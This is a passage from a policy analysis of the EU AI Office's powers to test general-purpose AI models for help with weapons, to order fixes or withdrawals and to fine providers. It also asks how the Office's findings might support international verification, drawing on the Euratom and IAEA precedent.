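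SaferAI's position might invite a different objection. It was one of the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and it is also part of the team that helps the Office assess providers. The rules on independence concern ties to providers, so this advocacy does not disqualify it. A company facing a fine could still argue that SaferAI wanted to find violations. (FAR.AI and SecureBio are also American organisations, which might make a Chinese company or government more suspicious.)

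### Expertise in other EU bodies

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, runs the scientific panel's secretariat together with the Office. The centre began as a nuclear research centre and still has nuclear laboratories that support safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone has diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. Its scientists could help the Office judge whether a model's advice on handling or detecting nuclear material is sound. But expertise in safeguards differs from expertise in bomb design, and the centre has had no comparable role in biological weapons.

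The EU also has agencies with relevant knowledge. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) supports the Commission's digital department, according to Agence Europe, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. For infectious diseases, the Office could turn to the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, whose specialists understand how outbreaks spread but are less likely to know where someone trying to make a pathogen would get stuck.

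The Commission also buys some expertise on weapons incidents for its foreign policy. For example, its *Strengthening crime scene forensics and prosecution capabilities in investigating CBRN incidents* (2026) concerns technical assistance in the Middle East. People who investigate attacks can recognise the materials and equipment involved, so the Office might find useful red-teamers among such contractors. In the longer term, it could also use results from a call under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The call, reproduced by Ideal-ist, is for new methods of evaluating general-purpose models, partly to support the Office.

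The EU has no defence ministry to bring weapons expertise together. Academic experts can assess much of the early work on a biological agent, because it overlaps with ordinary research. They know less about producing an agent in quantity and turning it into a weapon, because much of the experience with those steps comes from secret state programmes.

### Access to classified information

Secret information could improve the Office's tests. Records of past weapons programmes show which steps trained scientists failed at, and intelligence on current threats shows what attackers are trying to do. Without either, an evaluator might spend months testing whether a model can explain something that any determined group could learn from a textbook.

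Panel members must follow the Commission's rules on EU classified information, so the law allows for the possibility that they may see some. The July regulation requires independent experts from outside the panel to maintain professional secrecy and adequate information security, but it does not mention the rules on classified information for them. The Commission would have to apply those rules separately before sharing classified material with these experts.

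Under Commission Decision 2015/444, a person needs a professional reason to see a classified document. For anything above the lowest level of classification, they also need a security clearance, which depends on vetting by national authorities. Working for the Office or sitting on the panel is therefore not enough. The Commission may find it easier to get clearances for a few of its own staff than for a changing group of contractors, some of them outside the EU.

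A clearance also does not entitle its holder to demand a document. The government or institution that created the document generally controls who else may receive it. If a member state's intelligence service knows that a terrorist group is using AI to plan a chemical attack, that state decides whether to tell the Commission. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows member states to withhold information when they consider disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. Although the Office can compel a provider to answer its questions, it has no such power over an intelligence service.

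The problem is greatest for nuclear weapons. France is the only EU member state that has them, so it is the only one with current experience of designing them. It is also home to Mistral AI, one of the providers the Office supervises. If the Office asked French weapons scientists to judge a Mistral model, other governments could reasonably question the result, even if the scientists worked honestly.

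Using classified information would also make an evaluation harder to share. The Office might conclude that a model gives prohibited help because its answer matches a step in a secret report, but a foreign government could not check that conclusion without seeing the report. Tests that experts build from open scientific literature are easier to discuss with other states, though they might miss the steps that matter most.

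The Office could write its tests from open sources and ask cleared specialists in a defence ministry whether they omit anything important. The specialists could answer yes or no, or suggest a different emphasis, without explaining why. This would bring in some secret knowledge while keeping it out of the final report. However, the Office could not tell whether a ministry had steered it away from a capability the ministry wanted for itself.

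## Corrective measures, fines and how a case ends

If testers find that a model gives real help with a weapon, the Commission still has to get the provider to change the model or take it off the market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it demand such steps, and Article 101 lets it fine providers. The gaps between the two articles mostly affect cases about systemic risk.

### What the Commission can order

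The European Commission's *Article 93* (official text as of late July 2026) lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- Under point (a), the provider must take appropriate steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- Under point (b), it must mitigate a risk, provided that an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
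- Under point (c), it must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" sounds voluntary, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

Article 53 covers documentation, copyright and cooperation with the authorities, and Article 54 covers the EU representative. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test for systemic risks and mitigate them. So if a provider has never tested its model for help with pathogens, the Commission cannot use point (a) to order the tests. It could order the provider to complete its technical documentation, which must describe its testing, but the provider could comply by truthfully stating that it had done very little.

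Legal commentators tend not to discuss this omission. Both the Future of Life Institute and Christoph describe point (a) as a power to make providers comply with their obligations, without excluding Article 55. A court seems more likely to accept the narrow reading, which excludes Article 55, because the drafters could easily have added that article to the list. One could defend the broad reading with Article 53(3), which obliges providers to cooperate when the Commission exercises its powers, but a duty to cooperate with existing powers doesn't create a new one.

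For most measures against weapons uplift, the Commission would have to use point (b), which requires it to carry out its own evaluation. A provider's test results, a warning from a national institute or a leaked memo could justify starting an evaluation but could not replace it. The Commission had announced no evaluation by early December 2026, so it probably could not yet use point (b) against any model.

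Oddly, the most drastic measures have no such condition. As point (c) is worded, the Commission could order a model withdrawn based on documents alone, although it needs an evaluation to order a better filter. A court would presumably apply the EU's general principle of proportionality and ask why a milder measure would not have been enough.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could use them "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents.

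The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, even though point (a) omits that article. The Future of Life Institute reads Article 101 as covering such breaches and regards the power to fine as free-standing. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for not testing for biological risks without ever having ordered the tests. The threat of a fine may often work as well as an order, though more slowly.

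### What a withdrawal would achieve

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means returning a system already in use to the provider or disabling it. For a model on the provider's own servers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off customers in the EU, which the provider could do within a day.

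A recall would do little about an open model, because the provider cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission's measures also apply only to the EU market. A provider could withdraw a dangerous model there and keep selling it elsewhere, so a weapons ban would need other states to take similar action.

### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

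- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignores an information request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- denies the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine is the same for all four:

Maximum fine = 3% × T or €15 million, whichever is higher

Here T is the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so that is the maximum. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The rule switches from the fixed amount to the percentage at:

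€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Christoph wrongly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that refuse information or access. The figures probably come from Article 99(5), which sets them for misleading information about AI systems. At that rate, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €200 million, instead of €600 million, for keeping the Commission's testers out.

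The fixed amount of €15 million is useful against a small company with a dangerous specialised model, because 3% of the company's turnover might be trivial. But a state-funded laboratory with hardly any revenue might still regard €15 million as a minor expense.

Actual fines will probably be far below the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider made to it or under a code of practice. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, but the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the roughly €50 billion annual revenue of Temu's owner, PDD Holdings.

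Fines require intent or negligence, but corrective measures do not. Suppose a provider tests its model as well as anyone could, and a user then finds an unforeseen way to get instructions for making a toxin. The Commission could evaluate the model and demand a fix, but it would struggle to justify a fine. If the provider had known about the method for weeks and done nothing, negligence would be easy to show.

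### Stronger powers over AI systems

A one-off fine may not persuade a provider to open its model to testers. To get compliance, authorities often use periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of refusal. Article 101 mentions them in passing, but Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft procedural rules set grounds, a procedure or a maximum for them. The final rules don't either. Without a clear legal basis for these payments, the Commission would probably have to fine the provider, ask again and start another case if the provider still refused.

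The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission much stronger powers over some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* and Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* reproduce the new provisions, which differ from those on models as follows:

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office's supervision |
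|---|---|---|
| Inspection of business premises | No power in the Act's rules on models | Allowed at premises in the EU |
| Finding of non-compliance without a fine | No specific procedure | Office must adopt a decision if it finds non-compliance |
| Breach of a binding commitment | Not listed as a ground for a fine | Grounds for a fine and daily penalties |
| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but without rules | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

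For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum daily penalty would be about €2.7 million. At that rate, the penalties would total €600 million, the maximum one-off fine over a model, after 219 days of refusal.

A chatbot that a company builds on its own model is an AI system, so the Commission could try to investigate the chatbot instead of the model, but it would have to name a rule that the chatbot had broken. The Act's duties for ordinary chatbots mainly concern transparency, and the duty to mitigate systemic risk applies to models. The Commission therefore has stronger powers over chatbots than over models, but less law on weapons help to enforce against them.

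The procedure for systems is also unfinished. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission published draft rules on 12 October covering access to evidence and time limits, and planned to adopt them by the end of the year.

### Interim measures and their legal basis

An evaluation can take months, and a model could do serious harm in the meantime. Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation therefore allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to a breach.

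The requirement of a likely infringement could be hard to meet in an uplift case, because a model can be dangerous even if its provider broke no rule. A provider that tested carefully but missed an unforeseen method might have complied fully with the Act.

The Commission may also have lacked the power to adopt Article 5(3). CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act and the EU's regulation on market surveillance allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and a temporary ban on a product is hard to describe as either. The July amendments give CCIA Europe's argument some support, because they grant the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority only over AI systems.

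The Commission's best answer is that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation. On this view, Article 5(3) only sets conditions for the urgent use of a power that lawmakers had already granted. A helpful precedent is the 1980 *Camera Care* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. Uuk also defends the power, citing the precautionary principle in EU law and how quickly a model's failures can spread to products built on it.

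The Commission seems to have a fairly good case for ordering that a model be kept off the market. Its case for an urgent order to strengthen a filter seems weaker, because the Act allows mitigation measures only after an evaluation. This could push the Commission towards the harsher order even when a stronger filter would be enough.

Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine. The Commission could address this by also basing its order on Article 93(1)(c), so that a provider that ignored the order could be fined for failing to comply with a requested measure.

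CCIA Europe also objects that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. This objection is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act extends the procedural rights in the market surveillance regulation to model providers. Under those rules, an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure.

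The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens proceedings. Uuk called this an arbitrary constraint and asked the Commission to drop it, but it remains in the final text. If a danger emerged during proceedings, the Commission would have to use Article 93 directly.

### From opening a case to a decision

The Commission can request information, test a model and demand measures without opening formal proceedings. It opens them when it is considering a fine.

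It must then send the provider its preliminary findings (its provisional view of what the provider did wrong) and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total. Annexes that only contain evidence do not count towards the limit. Supporting documents that are not in an official EU language need a translation, which could take up much of a Chinese provider's 21 days. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases, and the option to exceed the page limit.

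A provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other parties' confidential information blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted documents, and they must not share them with the provider. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

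These rules would make secret evidence difficult to use. If a member state's intelligence service told the Commission that a terrorist group had got help from a model, the provider could argue that it could not defend itself against a report it had never seen. The Commission would do better to reproduce the dangerous answer in its own tests and base its findings on the results.

For a breach that ends on 1 March 2027, the Commission normally has until 1 March 2032 to impose a fine. If it sends the provider an information request in June 2030, it has until June 2035. Another request in 2034 would extend the deadline only to 1 March 2037, because ten years is the maximum. CCIA Europe wanted investigative steps to pause the five-year period instead of restarting it. Time the EU courts spend reviewing the Commission's decision does not count. Once a fining decision is final, the Commission has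 another five years to collect the money, and attempts to enforce payment restart that period.

### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. They can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, but cannot replace them with measures of their own.

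Judges can easily decide whether the Commission gave a provider enough time or disclosed the right documents, but they are less equipped to decide whether a 15-point rise in amateurs' success at a laboratory task is a "serious and substantiated concern". EU courts usually leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. A carefully documented evaluation would therefore matter as much in court as to a sceptical government.

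### Commitments, closing and reopening

The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by committing, during a structured dialogue, to measures that mitigate that risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding without finding a breach.

In a weapons case, a provider might promise to offer advanced biology functions only to verified laboratories and to repeat an agreed test after each update. Such promises could be more precise than anything in the Act. The Commission could negotiate the same limit on uplift with several providers, although each would have to agree.

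If a provider breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed. But it cannot fine the provider simply for breaking a commitment about a model, although it could if the commitment were about an AI system. To impose a fine, it would have to prove a breach of the Act, or turn the commitment into a formal request under Article 93 and fine the provider for ignoring the request. A request for mitigation would need an evaluation, so the Commission would be wise to complete one before accepting any commitments.

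If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a decision. That decision need not find that the model is safe, so it would not necessarily show other governments that it is. The Commission can reopen a case if, for instance, the measures it requested turn out not to work. The draft allowed it to do so "at any time", according to PPC Land. The final text drops those words, but the reasons it lists for reopening a case are still only examples. CCIA Europe had wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence.

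### How long a case might take

No case against a provider of a general-purpose model has yet gone through these stages. The DSA is the closest comparison, because the Commission enforces it directly against large platforms and many of the cases concern how well a company assessed and reduced its risks.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not sufficiently examined specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly. The Commission could make a similar argument against an AI provider that had tested its model with direct questions about toxins but never with a problem split into innocent-looking parts.

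The time from the opening of proceedings varied widely in five DSA cases:

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards in the TikTok Lite app | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| X, first decision | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 2 years |
| Temu, illegal products | October 2024 | Fine, then accepted action plan, October 2026 | 2 years to the plan |
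| Meta, reporting of illegal posts | April 2024 | No fine after a pledge, November 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 2 years 7 months so far |

The Temu case is still not quite over. The Commission published its preliminary findings nine months after it opened the case (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). After the fine, Temu had to submit an action plan, and it now has four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Commitments don't necessarily save time either. The Meta case described in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) took longer than the one in which X was fined.

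The TikTok Lite case was much faster because the Commission threatened at the outset to suspend the rewards programme, and TikTok stopped it in the EU within days. This suggests that a credible threat of interim measures can shorten a case considerably, so doubts about the legal basis for using them on AI models could make those cases slower.

On this record, a contested AI case would probably take two to three years from its opening, not counting earlier information requests and tests or any later court proceedings. It could be slower than a DSA case because, as Christoph notes, the DSA team had more staff and years of experience in competition law.

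New models appear much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. If the Commission had opened a two-year case about GPT-6 Astra that month, it would have reached a decision in September 2028. At OpenAI's recent pace, the next generation would have been on the market for almost a year by then.

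A late fine could still be worthwhile, because a company that tests one model badly will probably test the next one badly too. But a late order to withdraw the model would protect few people if most users had already moved to its successor. The Commission would also need a new evaluation before it could demand that the company mitigate the successor's risks.

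## What the Office's findings could certify, and to whom

However a case ends, the Commission issues nothing that it calls a certificate for a general-purpose model. A foreign government that wanted evidence about a developer would have to work with the Commission's other official acts, or with its silence:

| Act | What it attests | How long it holds | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that the Code of Practice is adequate | The Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | No expiry date, but the Commission must keep monitoring | Yes |
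| Decision closing a case | The Commission found no grounds for a fine | Until the Commission reopens the case | Only if the Commission chooses to publish it |
| Decision making commitments binding | The provider has promised certain measures against a systemic risk | No set period | Only if the Commission chooses to publish it |
| No action | Nothing definite | Until the next letter | Outsiders may not know whether the Commission has acted |

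The Commission published its finding on the Code on 1 August 2025, the day before providers' duties began, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The finding implies that a company that follows the Code should meet the Act's requirements, but outsiders still need evidence that a particular company follows it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the July 2026 amendments, requires the Commission and the AI Board to monitor how far participants achieve the Code's objectives. But the Commission only has to publish its assessment of the Code itself, which is less useful to a foreign government than the monitoring results would be.

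The rules on models do not require publication of decisions that close a case or make commitments binding. The European Commission's procedural rules let it ask companies to mark the confidential parts of a decision, which suggests that it expects to publish some decisions. For AI systems under the Office's supervision, the amendments require publication of decisions, including those that close a case, with the names of the parties and the main content. An outsider may therefore learn more about a closed case involving a company's chatbot than about one involving the model inside it.

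Even a published decision on commitments would show only what the provider had promised and that the Commission thought it was enough. To show that the provider had kept its promise, the Commission would also have to publish later test results. It could write that publication into the commitments, since a provider that wants to avoid a fine has some reason to agree.

The value of silence depends on how likely the Office is to catch a violation. Let v be the probability that an outsider gives to a provider violating a ban, and d the probability that the Office would by now have detected a violation and acted on it. If the outsider sees no action, the probability of a violation falls to:

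v(1 − d) / (1 − vd)

If v is 20%, silence lowers the probability only to about 18% when d is 10%, but to about 5% when d is 80%. For weapons risks, d is presumably low, because no evaluation had been announced by December 2026. The formula also assumes that the Office never acts against an innocent provider and that outsiders always hear about it when the Office acts.

### What Article 78 lets other states see

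Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, its experts and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If a government doubted a finding and asked to see the test transcripts a few years later, they might no longer exist.

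The article lets the Commission share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A treaty could provide such an arrangement, but a defence ministry or an arms control inspectorate may not count as a regulatory authority.

The amendments add a stricter limit for AI systems, allowing the Office to use the information it collects about them only for the purposes of the AI Act. If the Office inspected a company's premises over a chatbot and found evidence of help with weapons, it would have trouble justifying a report to a treaty body.

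In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can disclose information over a company's objection if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, and the Commission must then adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information. It can also make the company describe each redacted passage in non-confidential terms, so it could probably publish a good deal about how the company had tested its model without revealing a dangerous answer.

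Other states would still have no access to the model, because Article 92 reserves access for the Commission and the experts it appoints. But the Commission could appoint a scientist from a state that doubts its conclusion. Professional secrecy would prevent the scientist from passing details home, but the Commission could agree in advance to let the scientist say publicly whether its conclusion matched what the team saw. This would be cheap, and it seems possible under the current rules.

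States may also want to give the Commission their own evidence, and would need to know who else could see it. The rules on this for cases about AI systems are still in draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) recommends stronger protection for third parties that provide information.

### Conformity assessments before sale

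The amendments give the Office sole authority over most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include systems related to regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure or the courts, and some that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

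If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment before sale, the final text makes the Office responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies rather than the Office's own staff. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can immediately take the assessment away from it.

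Very few systems will go through this procedure. Outside assessment is limited to biometric systems and AI in regulated products, and the Office has no authority over most AI in those products. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can often assess their own systems if they follow harmonised standards. The requirements for these systems apply only from 2 December 2027.

Under current law, the assessments could not cover weapons. A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk, and no company will declare that its chatbot is intended to give weapons advice. The Commission can add new uses to the list of high-risk systems, but only in areas already on the list, such as education, employment and policing. Lawmakers would have to add an area for weapons risks and define it by what a system can do. Notified bodies can already apply for a category that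 covers generative AI systems, but they would also need biologists or weapons specialists.

The regulatory sandbox, the supervised trial that can end in written proof, is a more promising route. The amendments allow the Office to run its own sandbox for systems it supervises, so it could issue the proof itself. A company could volunteer a new chatbot for a trial that tested for weapons help, if the Office agreed to include those tests in the plan. But the sandbox gives priority to smaller companies and accepts only systems not yet on the market, and the authority's report on a trial becomes public only if the company consents.

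### From companies to states

The Office has some authority over states when they act as providers. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes public authorities and agencies. A state research institute that released a general-purpose model in the EU would have to answer the Office's questions as a company would, but a ministry that used a model only for secret military work would not have to.

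The Commission's main tool against a member state is the infringement procedure. The Commission sends the government a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. If the state ignores the judgment, the Court can order it to pay a lump sum or a periodic penalty. Other member states can also bring a case, but rarely do.

These proceedings can enforce only EU law. If a government told a developer to keep the Office's testers out, the Commission could sue the state for obstructing the AI Act, and the state would probably plead national security. If the same government used a model to design a pathogen for an attack, it would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, but the Commission would probably have no case under the AI Act.

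The absence of infringement proceedings is weak evidence too. The Commission is free not to start them, and it can usually keep the correspondence confidential. It cannot bring them against the United States or China, where most leading developers are based.

A state would also find it hard to prove its restraint by pointing to its laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that it leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in these fields, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. A government that had forbidden its army to use AI for biological weapons might have no public evidence of the ban.

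### A mandate, and the Council of Europe precedent

The Office would need a mandate from the EU's lawmakers to certify anything under a weapons treaty, because its current powers serve only the AI Act. The EU would also have to settle whether it could join the treaty alone or only alongside its member states.

A recent precedent is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) makes the EU, but not its member states, a party to the convention. The reasoning is that the EU has exclusive competence because the convention largely coincides with the AI Act, so joining it could affect common EU rules. The EU will apply the convention through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

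The same reasoning might apply to a treaty limited to models on the civilian market, but not to one that also covered armies and intelligence services, because national security remains each member state's sole responsibility. Under the decision, the Commission should refrain even from discussing AI activities related to national security at meetings of the convention's parties. The decision also leaves the question of who would join any future AI agreement to be settled case by case.

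Member states were reluctant to let the Commission speak alone even on human rights. Each may send a representative with the Commission's delegation. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state, and if it does not get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. Governments would presumably insist on more control over a treaty about weapons.

The convention is also a poor guide to how quickly others will follow. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had signed, but China and Russia had not. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council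 of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU is not a member, so all three of those were still missing.

### A prohibition that examiners can measure

An existing EU ban on an AI capability could serve as a starting point. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Office enforces this ban for chatbots that a company builds on its own model.

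Lawmakers could write a ban on weapons assistance in the same way. Under the recitals to the amendments, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. These safeguards can include data cleaning, refusal training and filters, which providers also use against weapons requests.

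Two differences would cause problems, however. Almost anyone can recognise a prohibited image, but only an expert can tell whether a protocol for making a toxin would work. The words "without significant technical modification" might also exempt open models whose refusals users can remove only by retraining them, and these could be the most dangerous kind of model for weapons assistance.

To be useful between rival states, the ban would probably need a numerical limit. For example, it could prohibit models that raise the success rate of people with one year of laboratory training by more than 10 percentage points on an agreed substitute task. The treaty would also have to specify who bears the burden of proof, because a small, inconclusive study would favour the provider if an examiner had to prove that the model exceeds the limit, but would count against the provider if it had to prove that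 the model stays below it.

The second rule is the one that would support a certificate, and it requires a fairly large study. Suppose a fraction p of people succeed without the model, and the model truly makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of d or more, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model that is exactly at the limit, the number needed in each group is approximately:

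n ≈ 6.18 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 40% and d at 10 points, the study would need about 297 people per group, or nearly 600 in total. Halving the limit to 5 points would require about four times as many. In either case, the study would have to be larger if the model helped a little but stayed within the limit.

### Reporting, and models that states run

The treaty would also need to give the Office a right, and preferably a duty, to report to the other parties. The July amendments contain a possible template. A national authority that suspects a breach involving an AI system the Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request for an assessment. Within four months, the Office must reply that it intends to use its powers or explain why it won't. If it proceeds, it must give periodic updates without disclosing confidential information.

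If treaty parties had the same right, Japan could ask the Office about a European model's help with toxins and would at least get a reasoned answer. The parties would still have to agree on what the updates contain and whether a provider could delay a report by going to court. Four months may also be too long if a model is already helping someone.

State-run models would need separate rules, and every member state would have to agree to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that governments can accept inspections of military sites, under procedures that let them protect unrelated secrets. But a ministry can copy a model to a computer in another building in minutes, while a chemical plant is hard to move. Inspectors who found no model at the declared site therefore could not rule out a copy elsewhere.

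A treaty could leave out military models and certify only the civilian market. This would still help address AI assistance to terrorists and criminals, but it would not reassure a government mainly worried about a rival's state weapons programme.

### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that accepts this civilian limit. States would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or individual models. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation would check that each jurisdiction met the international standards for oversight.

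Participating states would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could restrict exports of specialised chips to it. Enforcing these trade laws could also become a condition for certification. A state that stopped enforcing them would then risk losing its own certificate, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement rather than to achieve it.

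Trager and colleagues borrow features from the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They argue that states with leading AI companies would find national regulators easier to accept than foreign inspectors, who might leak industrial secrets. States with little capacity of their own could ask the proposed organisation to monitor companies for them.

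In this system, the organisation would examine the Office itself, checking whether it had adequate powers, a record of using them and enough experts. The EU would do well on powers but worse on its record and expertise, because the Office has a small safety team and has not announced any evaluations.

Certifying its own supervision suits the Office better than certifying models. Outsiders could check the number of its evaluations, the qualifications of its testers and the quality of its procedures without reading any of the models' dangerous answers. The certificate would also last longer than a finding about one version of a model, because the Office changes more slowly than the models it supervises.

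The Office could also help certify other jurisdictions, because it examines American and Chinese models if they are on the EU market. If an American regulator passed a model and the Office then found that the model gave serious help with a nerve agent, the organisation would have reason to look again at American oversight. This works only where the version sold in the EU resembles the one sold at home.

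A jurisdiction can have good oversight and still contain a company that breaks the rules, so a certificate for the EU would give a foreign government some confidence in European developers as a group but would not prove that a particular model complied with a ban. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI built under the direct authority of the state for military or intelligence purposes. They think arms control for such systems would be slower and harder, though civilian rules could be a testing ground for it.

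### Why outside states did not rely on Euratom alone

Europe has tried before to persuade the rest of the world to rely on European inspectors. A 1957 treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), mainly to develop a civil nuclear industry. Euratom also has inspectors, now part of the Commission, who check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use.

In the 1960s, the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide who would verify that states without nuclear weapons were not making them. The obvious candidate was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has members around the world. According to a history published by the IAEA, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, backed by the European Commission, wanted Euratom's inspections to count as equal to the IAEA's and to exempt them from IAEA inspections. Opponents of international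 inspection also feared that it could lead to industrial espionage, much as AI companies now worry about testers who have their models' weights.

The first American draft of the verification clause named the IAEA. A negotiating history hosted by PNNL, a US national laboratory, gives partly practical reasons for this. Most states at the Geneva conference belonged to the IAEA, but only Italy belonged to the Common Market. The United States had also failed to find a position on inspections that Euratom's members could agree on.

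The Soviet Union also objected on principle, arguing that Euratom would amount to self-inspection because its members were Western allies checking one another. It was especially worried about West Germany. An exemption would have been hard to confine to Europe, since Japan wanted terms as good as Euratom's.

Stronger legal powers would not have answered this objection, because Euratom's inspectors already had the right to enter places that held civil nuclear material. The Office has no right under the rules on models to enter a provider's premises. If outsiders would not rely on Euratom alone, they are unlikely to rely on the Office alone to verify compliance with a ban on weapons assistance.

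The eventual compromise kept both sets of inspectors. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/193* (1973) contains the agreement between the agency, Euratom and seven of Euratom's members, including West Germany and Italy. Euratom continues its own inspections, and the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through independent measurements. The IAEA must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, so it can rely on some of Euratom's work without trusting all of it.

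An international body could check the Office in a similar way, by repeating a random sample of its tests on the same version of a model. Suppose the Office reported 300 test results, of which 15 were false. If the other body repeated 50 of the tests, its chance of picking at least one of the false results would be:

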